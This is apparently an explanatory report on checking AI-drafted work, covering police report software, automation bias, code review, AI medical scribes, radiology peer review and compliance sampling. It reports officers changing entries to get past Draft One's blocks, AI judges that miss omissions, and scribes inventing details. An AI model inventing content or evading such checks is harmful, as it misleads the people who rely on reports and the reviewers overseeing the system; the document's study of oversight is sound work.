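Agencies can now also run a report of all Draft One use across their officers, which would have avoided the problem in Lafayette. Agencies can block drafts for certain types of incident. By default, for example, Draft One does not draft reports about felonies or incidents that ended in an arrest. The logs show whether an officer requested a draft for a blocked type of incident and then changed the entry to get around the block.

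In an invented example, a woman tells an officer that her neighbour kicked down her fence. The officer repeats her account to the neighbour, who says "yeah" at each pause, and the AI's draft states that he agreed he had kicked the fence. The officer adds a description of the broken panels, leaves the sentence about the neighbour unchanged, and signs. In its investigation, EFF asked whether the software might mistake a "yeah" that only means "I'm listening" for a confession.

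| What the sergeant compares | What it can reveal | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and signed report | The neighbour never clearly admitted anything | Whether the mistake began with the officer or the AI |
| Original draft and signed report | The sentence came from the AI, and the officer left it alone | Whether the officer checked it |
| Transcript and original draft | The AI read "yeah" as agreement | Where a detail came from if it isn't in the transcript |

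Only the first comparison was possible in mid-2025. It would have been enough to correct this report, and it remains the most important of the three because neither the draft nor the transcript is evidence of what happened at the fence. The sergeant can use the second comparison to decide what to do next. If the officer wrote the sentence, the sergeant needs to talk to the officer. If the AI wrote it, other officers have probably signed similar sentences, and the sergeant should look for them and report the problem.

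The third comparison is incomplete because Axon logs that an officer added notes before generating a draft but doesn't store the notes. A healthcare worker told the Assembly committee about an AI system that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. If a police draft contained a similar invention, the sergeant would find no mention of drug use in the transcript but couldn't rule out that it came from the officer's notes.

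Before approving the report, the sergeant can send it back while the officer still remembers the conversation and before a prosecutor has acted on it. After approval, the sergeant can no longer prevent the first use of a bad sentence, but can compare a month of one officer's reports with the original drafts. If the officer had only filled in placeholders in forty reports, the sergeant would have reason to play some of the recordings. That pattern wouldn't prove carelessness, since the drafts may have been good.

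### Does being answerable make people check more?

California's signature requirement rests partly on the idea that people check more carefully when they must answer for the result. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits. They distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice even though better information is available. The officer who signed the sentence about the fence made a commission error.

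In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how large the effect can be. Eighty students performed a simple flight task on a computer, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, of which students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. The aid was still worth having, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of all 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

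Early results suggested that accountability helps people work with automation. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) drew on studies of two groups of people in a simulated cockpit and found that those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias. Wilkins's thesis on accountability in work with automation lists a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick among the studies in which accountability improved performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made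 accountable.

A study of professional pilots is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers went back through the data, they found that pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever condition they had been in. This may mean that accountability works when people feel it. It may equally mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check more, in which case adding a signature line would not change anyone's behaviour.

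The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This matters for Draft One because officers use its standard statement to say whether the report matches their recollection. An officer who has just read a fluent account of the incident may remember it as the draft describes it. The cockpit study didn't test this with police reports, but it is a good reason for the sergeant to check the recording instead of asking the officer whether a sentence sounds right.

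Adding a second person or an instruction to check may not help much either. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some received the usual training, some were told to verify all of the aid's output, and some were also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation. Working in pairs, seeing the prompt and being told to verify made no difference to either kind of error. Only the training about errors helped, reducing commission errors from 3.84 out of six with the usual training to 2.59, but it had no effect on omissions.

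A sergeant reads the report later and can send it back, whereas the second student watched the screen at the same time as the first and also had multiplication problems to solve. But sergeants are busy too, and an officer who expects the sergeant to catch mistakes may check less carefully.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. In Draft One, accepting a sentence takes no work, but checking it requires finding the right moment in the recording.

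Accountability can also change behaviour in ways that have little to do with checking. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins asked 40 people to manage resources with an AI agent and told half of them to expect to justify their strategy. Accountability made people share more, but this doesn't show whether they would notice the agent's mistakes. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, cites earlier research in which people who had to answer to somebody made worse decisions because they tried to guess what that person wanted. An officer whose sergeant praises tidy, confident reports may well leave an error in place if it is written that way.

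### Accountability for process or for outcome

A sergeant can hold an officer accountable for how they checked a draft or for whether the report turned out to be right. Psychologists call these process accountability and outcome accountability. Many have favoured process accountability because people who worry about results may become anxious and think less clearly. Most of the evidence for this view came from short laboratory sessions, which gave people little chance to learn from their mistakes.

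In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer test. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people to four groups in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. One group was accountable for process, meaning how well its members followed guidelines for good forecasting. Another received the same guidelines but was accountable only for results. A third, hybrid group was accountable for both, and a control group was accountable for neither.

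Accountable forecasters beat the control group. Those who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and their lead grew over time. But process accountability made people better at passing on what they knew, so others who read their explanations improved too. The hybrid group was more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group. Chang and colleagues caution that these comparisons depend on how good the process rules are, since vague or burdensome guidelines would make process accountability look worse than it is.

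A sergeant can't easily judge police reports by their outcomes because, unlike forecasts, they mostly have no date on which everyone learns the answer. Nobody may ever find out that the neighbour was only being polite. Most supervisors therefore judge the process, and in practice the part of it that leaves a trace, which is the signature. A sergeant can create outcomes, though, by choosing a few signed reports at random each week, comparing them with the recordings, and showing the officers what they missed. An officer who also has to explain how they decide which sentences to check would then be answerable for both process and outcome, as the hybrid group in the tournament was. Applying this to police reports is an extrapolation, since the tournament involved no AI drafts, but the checks require little beyond the sergeant's time.

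### When there is more work than reviewers can read

The main difficulty is time. A sergeant who receives 15 reports in a shift, each with 20 minutes of recording, would need five hours to watch everything. Software companies faced a similar problem earlier, and because their tools log every review, researchers can see what the reviewers did.

A pull request is a programmer's proposed change to a company's code, which a colleague usually reads and approves before it is merged into the main code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect, they compared each developer's monthly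 output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

Average output per active developer rose from 21 pull requests a month to 44. In their most cautious main model, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI. By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

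| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and to have approved the rest without comment. However, a reviewer may also approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, and the logs don't show how carefully anyone read. The review figures are also trends over time with no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence about cause than the output figures.

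Quality did not collapse by the available measures. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell a little. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The merge rate is nearly useless here as a sign of quality. If reviewers approve more easily, bad changes get merged along with good ones and the rate stays high. Reverts are better evidence because somebody has to notice a problem after the merge. But they capture only problems that somebody noticed soon and chose to fix by undoing the change, so they miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that works but that no one on the team understands. A flat revert rate also hides growth in the number of reverts. At the usage levels of April 2026, each developer's reverts rose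 by about 1.4 times, while their pull requests rose 1.8 times. He et al. conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with generous budgets and many new code repositories.

In two studies, reviewers did scrutinise AI work. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those written by AI drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents attracted more comments on average than those from people. The evidence from open-source projects is mixed, however. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without any explicit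 review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an analysis of repositories from 224 organisations, AI-assisted pull requests typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than others. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very prolific contributors may explain it.

The company in He's study kept up mainly by letting work bypass human reviewers. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive human review took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. More AI review may not remove the burden. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combined survey data with interviews, found no support for the idea that AI reviewers eliminate the difficulties with volume. Developers also have to check the AI's comments, and 89% of those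 surveyed did so on pull requests they were reviewing.

Police sergeants probably won't have three times as many reports to review, because the number of incidents doesn't depend on how fast officers can write. The Assembly committee also cited the only randomised trial of AI report writing at the time, which found no measurable time saving for officers. But each report now has more material behind it, because there is an original draft to read as well as a recording. Ordinary software can highlight the differences between the draft and the report in seconds, but the riskiest sentences may be among those left unchanged.

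He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and set targets for how thoroughly changes are reviewed as well as how many. A police agency could apply this to the sentences in a report. The sergeant would check every alleged confession, threat or consent to a search against the recording before approving the report, and spot-check the rest at random afterwards. For the fence report, that means listening to perhaps two minutes of conversation.

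## How do quality reviewers find and correct errors?

A quality reviewer reads work that somebody has already approved, looking for errors and their causes. The reviewer chooses cases, judges them against a written standard, and compares the judgements with a colleague's. The people who did the work then hear the results, and some months later the reviewer checks whether the work has improved.

Much of the evidence on these steps comes from medicine. Radiologists have scored one another's readings of scans for more than twenty years, and many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to sign.

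### Choosing the cases

Suppose the insurer refuses 2,000 claims in a month, and in 40 of them the assistant never received page two of a report. A random sample of 50 refused claims would include one of these 40 on average, but about a third of such samples would include none. A reviewer who opened the files of people who had complained would probably find the fault sooner, because some of those people would have sent page two again.

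The insurer can't tell from complaints how common the fault is, because it doesn't know how many claimants gave up. To find out, it needs a random sample large enough to support the assurance it wants to give. People complain only about what they notice, and a patient whose note omits an allergy may never read the note. The reviewer can also look for warning signs in the record, such as a one-minute confirmation or a report that reached the assistant with a page missing, but this works only for faults that somebody has thought of in advance.

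*CAR Peer Learning Guide* (Torres, Costa and colleagues, 2022), the Canadian Association of Radiologists' guidance, describes a study in which radiologists compared random case selection with other methods. Reviewers found no discrepancy in 97.4% of 1,690 randomly selected cases and only minor ones in the rest. All 190 cases selected in other ways had a discrepancy, which was significant or major in 130. Presumably most of the 190 came up for review because something already looked wrong, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. But they are clearly more useful than the random cases to a department that wants material to learn from.

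### Scoring every case with an AI model

Instead of choosing which cases to review, an organisation can have another AI model score every case. This is cheap, but it helps only if the model recognises errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 pairs of clinical notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one planted error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered fact. An AI judge read the consultation transcript and scored each note.

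Eight judge designs were scored on how well they told a flawed note from a clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. When given one note at a time, as in real use, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than clean ones.

Omissions are harder for the model judges to catch than false statements, probably because a judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to compare. Rewording the instructions or taking several votes changed how often the judges raised an alarm, but didn't make the alarms usefully more accurate. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. One prompt of this kind caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions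 and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 150 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, the model would catch about 55 of them, miss 95 and wrongly flag 53 clean notes. Results may differ on real notes, since the researchers had to reset the alarm threshold when they moved from their test notes to those of commercial scribes.

AI models do better at checking what a note contains. In a 2026 test that Fox and colleagues cite, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays. A clinic could reasonably use such a checker to flag doubtful statements, but it would still need people to look for what is missing. An AI reviewer with the same incomplete file as the insurer's assistant would probably have approved the refusal too.

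### Judging against a written standard

How many errors a reviewer finds depends heavily on how the standard defines an error. If the insurer counts only refusals that a document from the claimant would have overturned, the refused claim is an error because of page two. If it also counts refusals where the handler didn't open every document, many correct refusals count as errors too.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, measured how much this matters. The researchers put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models proposed possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each one. Under this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. The figure fell to 24.8% when the researchers excluded invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's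 record might have got right.

Many of the errors concerned allergies and medicines. Two of the products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still included an examination section describing the patient's rash.

The researchers then had the same model review 1,295 of the possible errors again under a lenient instruction. It upheld 79.0% of them, compared with 9.3% under the strict one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. The strict standard also excluded some real problems. A physician on the research team read nine possible errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and considered all nine genuine. Readers therefore learn very little from a hospital's error rate for its scribe unless the hospital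 also publishes the standard it used.

Differences in standards may explain why audits of scribes disagree. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits, but only 23.1% in *One note in three*. The results are closer when researchers count notes with omissions instead of individual errors. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for which 31 physicians rated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. Both of Fox's studies are preprints, and AI models did most of the judging, although an independent clinician upheld all 12 confirmed errors in a random sample.

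People make mistakes in notes too. HealthDay (2026) reported a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note takers, in which the human notes scored higher across five standardised cases. An earlier comparison from a scribe vendor, which Fox and colleagues cite, found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same encounters. A reviewer who reads only AI-drafted notes may blame the scribe for errors that doctors would also have made.

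### Errors that survive the clinician's review

The figures from *One note in three* are for drafts. Vendors and hospitals usually reassure people that a clinician reads and signs every note, but there is much less evidence about how many errors remain after that. *For the record*, a 2026 review of the technology, cites figures for notes made with speech recognition, where significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after review. This improvement may not carry over to scribes, because speech recognition writes down what the doctor dictates, while a scribe also selects what to leave out.

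Doctors vary a great deal in how much they correct. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British GPs who use ambient AI tools in 2026. 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. 41% said they corrected nearly every document, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. These are the GPs' own estimates, and a doctor who checks less will also find fewer errors.

Records of edits are more objective. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders compared drafts with final notes from 200 encounters. Clinicians most often changed orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and changed language style much less often (7.2%). But edits show only errors that clinicians caught or sentences they didn't like. To count the errors that remain, somebody has to compare the signed note with the recording.

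Some mistakes are easy to catch. A Dutch-speaking cardiology team reports in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that its scribe turned the drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care. In an experiment with planted errors that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as factual errors. A researcher quoted in The Hospitalist says omissions are harder to spot because the rest of the note still reads coherently. The experiment is better evidence than one expert's impression, but its result may not hold for a tired doctor at the end of a clinic.

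Even the recording may mislead a reviewer. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in the note, and another repeated 12. A reviewer who compared the note only with the interpreter's English would have missed these errors.

### Comparing reviewers

Suppose two reviewers at the insurer read the same 100 refusals. Each flags 10 as wrong, and they have five of these in common.

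| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **A does not flag** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 files, but 85 of those are files that neither flagged. When errors are rare, two reviewers will agree on most files even if they flag different ones. If each had picked 10 files at random, both would flag a given file 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and neither would flag it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% of files.

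Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that the reviewers could have reached:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 0 means that reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Reviewers A and B scored a little under halfway between the two. At least one of them flagged 15 files, but both flagged only five of those. If A flags a handler's refusal, there is about an even chance that B would have flagged it too.

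Kappa also depends on how common the errors are. If each reviewer had flagged 50 files, 45 of them the same, they would still have agreed on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. For the same reason, the 93.2% agreement between the AI checker and the clinicians may look better than it is if nearly all the statements were correct. Two reviewers can also have a kappa of 1 and both be wrong, for example if neither received page two.

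The ten disputed files are the most useful because the reviewers can go through them together and find the words in the standard that they read differently. They can then rewrite those words and try again on new files. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the severity of details in notes without a written rubric, kappa was 0.177. With a rubric it was 0.662, but the pair of models and the items had also changed, so the rubric may not account for all of the increase. A rating scale doesn't guarantee agreement between people. *One note in three* cites an older study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note on an established quality scale had a correlation of only 0.07.

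### Radiology's move from scores to peer learning

RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology (ACR), began in 2002 and became the leading method of radiology peer review in the United States, according to Chaudhry, Del Gaizo and colleagues, in *Forty-One Million RADPEER Reviews Later*. Radiologists do the reviewing during their normal work. As ACR's *RADPEER* page explains, a radiologist who reads a new scan often has earlier images of the same part of the body, and can score the colleague who interpreted those. The scale runs as follows:

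- 1: the reviewer agrees with the earlier reading
- 2: there is a discrepancy, but of a kind that radiologists would not ordinarily be expected to catch
- 3: there is a discrepancy that radiologists should catch most of the time

Scores of 2 and 3 also carry a letter, a or b, for whether the discrepancy is likely to matter clinically.

Comparing each reading with what the patient turned out to have would be better. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* explains that this would take too long and cost too much across all of radiology, so agreement between radiologists became the accepted substitute. Departments often selected cases at random to calculate an error rate for each radiologist.

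In one survey that Torres and colleagues cite, only 19.8% of radiologists felt that peer review had changed how they practised, and only 13.2% took part for any reason other than a hospital or accreditation requirement. Another study found that radiologists were more likely to report a discrepancy in a colleague's work shortly after someone had reported one in theirs. One department reviewed more than 42,000 reports over 42 months and found a potentially meaningful discrepancy in 0.5%, while use of the system fell by 56%.

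That 0.5% probably understates how common errors are. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* concludes that scoring led people to under-report errors and very rarely identified a poorly performing radiologist. When consultants checked 1,250 CT reports by trainees for *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, they disagreed with 14%, and 6% of the reports had a clinically significant discrepancy. Trainees make more mistakes than their seniors, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

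Many departments have since moved to peer learning. Radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, including difficult findings that a colleague got right, and nobody scores the cases. A group discusses selected cases without naming the radiologist, and the department may then change a scanning protocol or a report template. Departments usually keep the cases out of performance reviews so that radiologists will submit them.

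*Transitioning to Peer Learning* (Lee, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) compared a year of each system in one network of hospitals and clinics. *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* (Sharpe, Huffman and colleagues, 2018) made a similar comparison in a department at Kaiser Permanente, a US healthcare group.

| Measure | Scored review | Peer learning |
|---|---|---|
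| Lee: cases in a year | 5 significant discrepancies | 416 submissions of all kinds |
| Sharpe: radiologists taking part each month | 5.0 | 35.2 |
| Sharpe: cases submitted each month | 3.0 | 36.0 |
| Sharpe: improvement projects in the study period | 5 | 61 |

Lee's figures exaggerate the change because the 416 submissions include minor discrepancies, and 35.1% of the submissions were "great calls", which are not errors. Still, 16 of the 22 radiologists surveyed said that peer learning contributed more to their development than the old system did, though nine found the old system easier to use.

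These are all measures of activity or opinion, and neither comparison reported whether radiologists later missed fewer tumours or fractures. HealthManagement (2023) claims that the overall prevalence of errors in radiology has not changed significantly since the 1960s. That would be discouraging for every method of review, but radiologists now read far more complicated scans, so a steady error rate could hide considerable improvement.

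A department that gives up scores and random selection also loses its error rates. A Health Imaging article suggests that managers can look for poor performers through complaints from referring doctors, anonymous evaluations by trainees, and serious incidents, and that simulation tests competence more objectively than sampled cases do. *Current State of Peer Learning in Radiology* (Sharpe, Tarrant and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey in which 53% of respondents used peer learning, though only 6% of the ACR members invited had replied. The ACR has since announced that it plans to replace RADPEER in summer 2026 with a program that combines peer review and peer learning.

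### Hindsight bias

People who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how easily somebody could have foreseen it. RADPEER's method makes this hindsight bias more likely. A radiologist who has just seen a large tumour on today's scan knows where to look on last year's and finds a faint shadow there. It seems obvious that the colleague who read that scan should have reported it. Torres and colleagues warn of this risk in reviews of earlier scans, and Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* reports criticism of the programme for not blinding its reviewers.

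A department can reduce the bias by giving last year's scan to somebody who doesn't know what happened next. It should also mix in scans from patients who stayed well, because otherwise the reviewer will guess that there is something to find. Fox and colleagues tested their AI panel in a similar way. They gave a physician a shuffled, unlabeled set of 21 errors the panel had confirmed and nine it had rejected. The physician upheld 20 of the 21 confirmed errors.

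To judge what the handler could reasonably have decided on the refused claim, a blinded reviewer would receive only what the handler saw at 10:31, which the decision record preserves. The reviewer might well refuse the claim too, which would give the insurer less reason to blame the handler's judgement and more reason to check the import step. But the reviewer can't discover from the handler's screen alone that page two is missing, so the insurer also needs a second review, with the whole file and the outcome, to find out what went wrong.

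### Feeding the results back

After finding an error, a reviewer first has the individual case corrected. For example, an insurer has to reopen a claim, or a clinic has to correct a note. Reviewers also tell people how well they are doing, which is meant to prevent further errors. Researchers call this audit and feedback, and have tested it in health care far more thoroughly than any other part of quality review. *Audit and feedback*, the latest review on the subject from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, covers 292 randomised trials.

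On average, feedback increased the share of cases in which professionals did what they were supposed to do by 6.2 percentage points. For example, doctors who had followed a prescribing guideline in 60 of 100 cases would follow it in about 66 after feedback. The effects varied widely. The median improvement was 2.7 points, and at least a quarter of the outcomes stayed the same or got worse.

Feedback tended to work better when it:

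- concerned an important problem on which people had a lot of room to improve
- described the individual's own work, not the team's
- compared that work with the best performers or a benchmark, since comparison with the average showed no clear benefit
- came from a respected colleague whom the recipient already knew
- involved conversation as well as a written report
- included a specific plan for improvement

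The evidence for most of these features comes from comparing trials that also differed in other ways, so it is less certain than the evidence for the average effect. Oddly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. The evidence runs only to June 2020, before doctors had AI scribes that draft whole notes, so expecting the same gain when people check AI drafts is an extrapolation.

On this evidence, the insurer would do better to have an experienced colleague go through two of the handler's own files with them than to email everyone a monthly error rate. The colleague could show how the best reviewers notice a missing page, and the two could agree that the handler will compare page counts before confirming a refusal.

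To find out whether this worked, the reviewer has to measure again with the same selection method and the same standard. The number of cases in Lee's department rose from five to 416, but nobody took this to mean that its radiologists had become that much worse. Fox's model upheld eight times as many errors after a change in its instructions. Reviewers' standards can also drift even when nobody rewrites them. A simple check is to mix some of last year's files in with this year's, without dates. If the reviewer now finds more errors in the old files than the first time, at least part of any change in the error rate comes from the reviewer.

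## How do compliance and risk teams use records for assurance?

A quality reviewer who notices the plumber's missing page can get one claim reopened. The insurer's compliance team has to check what managers have told the board, which is that a handler reviews every refusal, and find out whether it is true across tens of thousands of decisions. Auditors call this kind of review a control, meaning a step that should prevent or catch a particular kind of error.

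### The three lines model

Many banks and insurers divide this work according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors published in its current form in 2020. At the insurer, the first line is the handlers, their managers and the service owner, who run the service and manage its risks day to day. The second line is compliance and risk staff, who help set the controls, test them, and challenge the claims department when the controls fail. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and answers to the board rather than management.

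The division matters because people who run a service have reasons to prefer a flattering test. Suppose senior managers judge the claims department on how fast it settles claims, and the department also tests its own control. It may well count a click on "confirm" as a review, and could then truthfully report that handlers reviewed 100% of refusals. A compliance analyst has less reason to avoid asking whether the handler opened the plumber's report. Internal audit can later take 20 files that compliance passed, repeat the test, and check whether anybody acted on the failures compliance found in other files. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which covers statistical models at US banks, internal auditors generally don't repeat the validation of a model. They evaluate whether the bank's validation and other model controls are rigorous.

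The people who know that the import service struggles with scanned reports work in or near the claims department, so a more distant analyst who has never seen an import log may carefully test the wrong thing. The Federal Reserve calls good scrutiny "effective challenge", and expects challengers to have the expertise to criticise a model, the standing to get it changed and enough independence to stay objective. It also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the work, not on the bank's organisation chart. This is sensible, although a board can see a reporting line much more easily than rigour. Showing three lines of defence on a chart is little evidence of good scrutiny by itself. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, recalls that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit.

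### From a control to a testable claim

Nobody can test "a handler reviews every refusal" as it stands, because the sentence leaves open which refusals it covers and what a review is. The compliance team has to fill in the gaps before it looks at any results:

| Part of the claim | Question | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Which decisions does the claim cover? | Every refusal letter sent in March and April, as listed by the letter service |
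| Record | Where is the evidence? | The decision record, the portal's list of uploads and the claims system's log of opened files |
| Pass rule | What counts as a review? | Before the letter went out, a handler with authority for the amount opened every document the claimant had sent and gave a reason specific to the claim |
| Missing evidence | What if there is no record? | The refusal fails |
| Response | What do failures lead to? | One failure leads to an investigation; five in a sample of 300 lead the insurer to suspend the assistant's refusals |

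The population comes from the letter service's list because the claims department doesn't control it. The rule about missing evidence prevents a tester from quietly replacing an incomplete file with a complete one.

The refusal of the dishwasher claim fails this test because the handler opened neither page of the report. But if the pass rule were worded slightly differently, requiring handlers to open every document in the claims system, a handler who read page one would have passed without seeing page two, which never reached that system. Auditors distinguish this kind of fault, in a control's design, from a fault in its operation, where people don't do what the control requires. Sampling files mainly exposes faults in operation. To find a design fault, somebody has to follow a claim from the portal to the letter and check what could go missing at each step.

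US bank examiners may now look for similar precision about AI systems themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners in November 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests that banks state a system's boundaries "in terms that can be tested". Examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable.

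The test of the handler's review also checks whether the handler reviewed the refusal properly, so it fails a correct refusal that nobody reviewed and passes a wrong one that a handler read carefully. The compliance team therefore needs to know both the share of refusals that handlers reviewed properly and the share that were wrong. If handlers review 99% of refusals properly but the error rate doesn't fall, they are following the control as written, but it has little value.

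### What a clean sample shows

In March and April the insurer makes 40,000 claims decisions, of which 4,000 are refusals. The compliance team draws 300 of the 40,000 at random, rereads each file in full and finds no errors. To see what this establishes, let p be the true error rate. The chance that all 300 files are free of errors is roughly (1 − p)^300. The team looks for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

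(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the true error rate were about 1%, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors one time in 20, and at higher rates this would happen less often. A team that finds no errors in such a sample can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Auditors can estimate this limit by dividing three by the sample size. With one error in the sample, the limit would be about 1.6%.

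A rate below 1% sounds reassuring, but 1% of 40,000 is 400 wrong decisions. The sample is even weaker evidence about rare, serious errors. Suppose 20 of the refusals are seriously wrong. Each has a chance of 300 in 40,000, or 0.75%, of landing in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0075)^20 ≈ 0.14

The team would see none of the 20 about six times out of seven. It would have to read about 5,600 files to have a 95% chance of including at least one. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 930 hours, compared with 50 hours for the sample of 300.

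These figures also depend on the testers recognising every error they read. If they recognise only half, their chance of finding at least one of the 20 errors drops to 7%, and a sample in which they find none supports an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate.

Restricting the sample to refusals already helps a great deal, but if the 20 errors all came from the fault that drops page two, the team could find them with less reading by using a targeted test. A simple search of two months' refusals would list the 80 or so in which the assistant received fewer pages than the claimant uploaded.

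| Test | Files to read | Chance of including at least one of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all decisions | 300 | 14% |
| Random sample of refusals | 300 | 79% |
| Every refusal with a page missing | 80 | 100% |

Other targeted tests could cover large claims, refusals confirmed within a few seconds, claims that a handler later reopened, and the first week after an update to the assistant. The team still needs the random sample, because targeted tests catch only faults that somebody has anticipated and can't supply an overall error rate. If the assistant also misreads reports written in Welsh, for example, the search for missing pages won't reveal this, but a random sample might include such a report.

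A single error in the sample may justify searching the whole population for similar ones. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that, after an AI system makes an error, the OCC suggests banks identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that the repair is complete. If the insurer corrected only the files in the sample, nearly all of the affected claimants would remain unpaid.

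The result also goes out of date. If the vendor updates the assistant on 1 May, a clean sample from March and April is poor evidence about May, even if the handlers and the policy wording stay the same. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes the OCC's view that validation at one point in time may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes with updates or prompts, or whose answers vary between runs. If each decision record includes the assistant's version, the team can at least compare results before and after a change.

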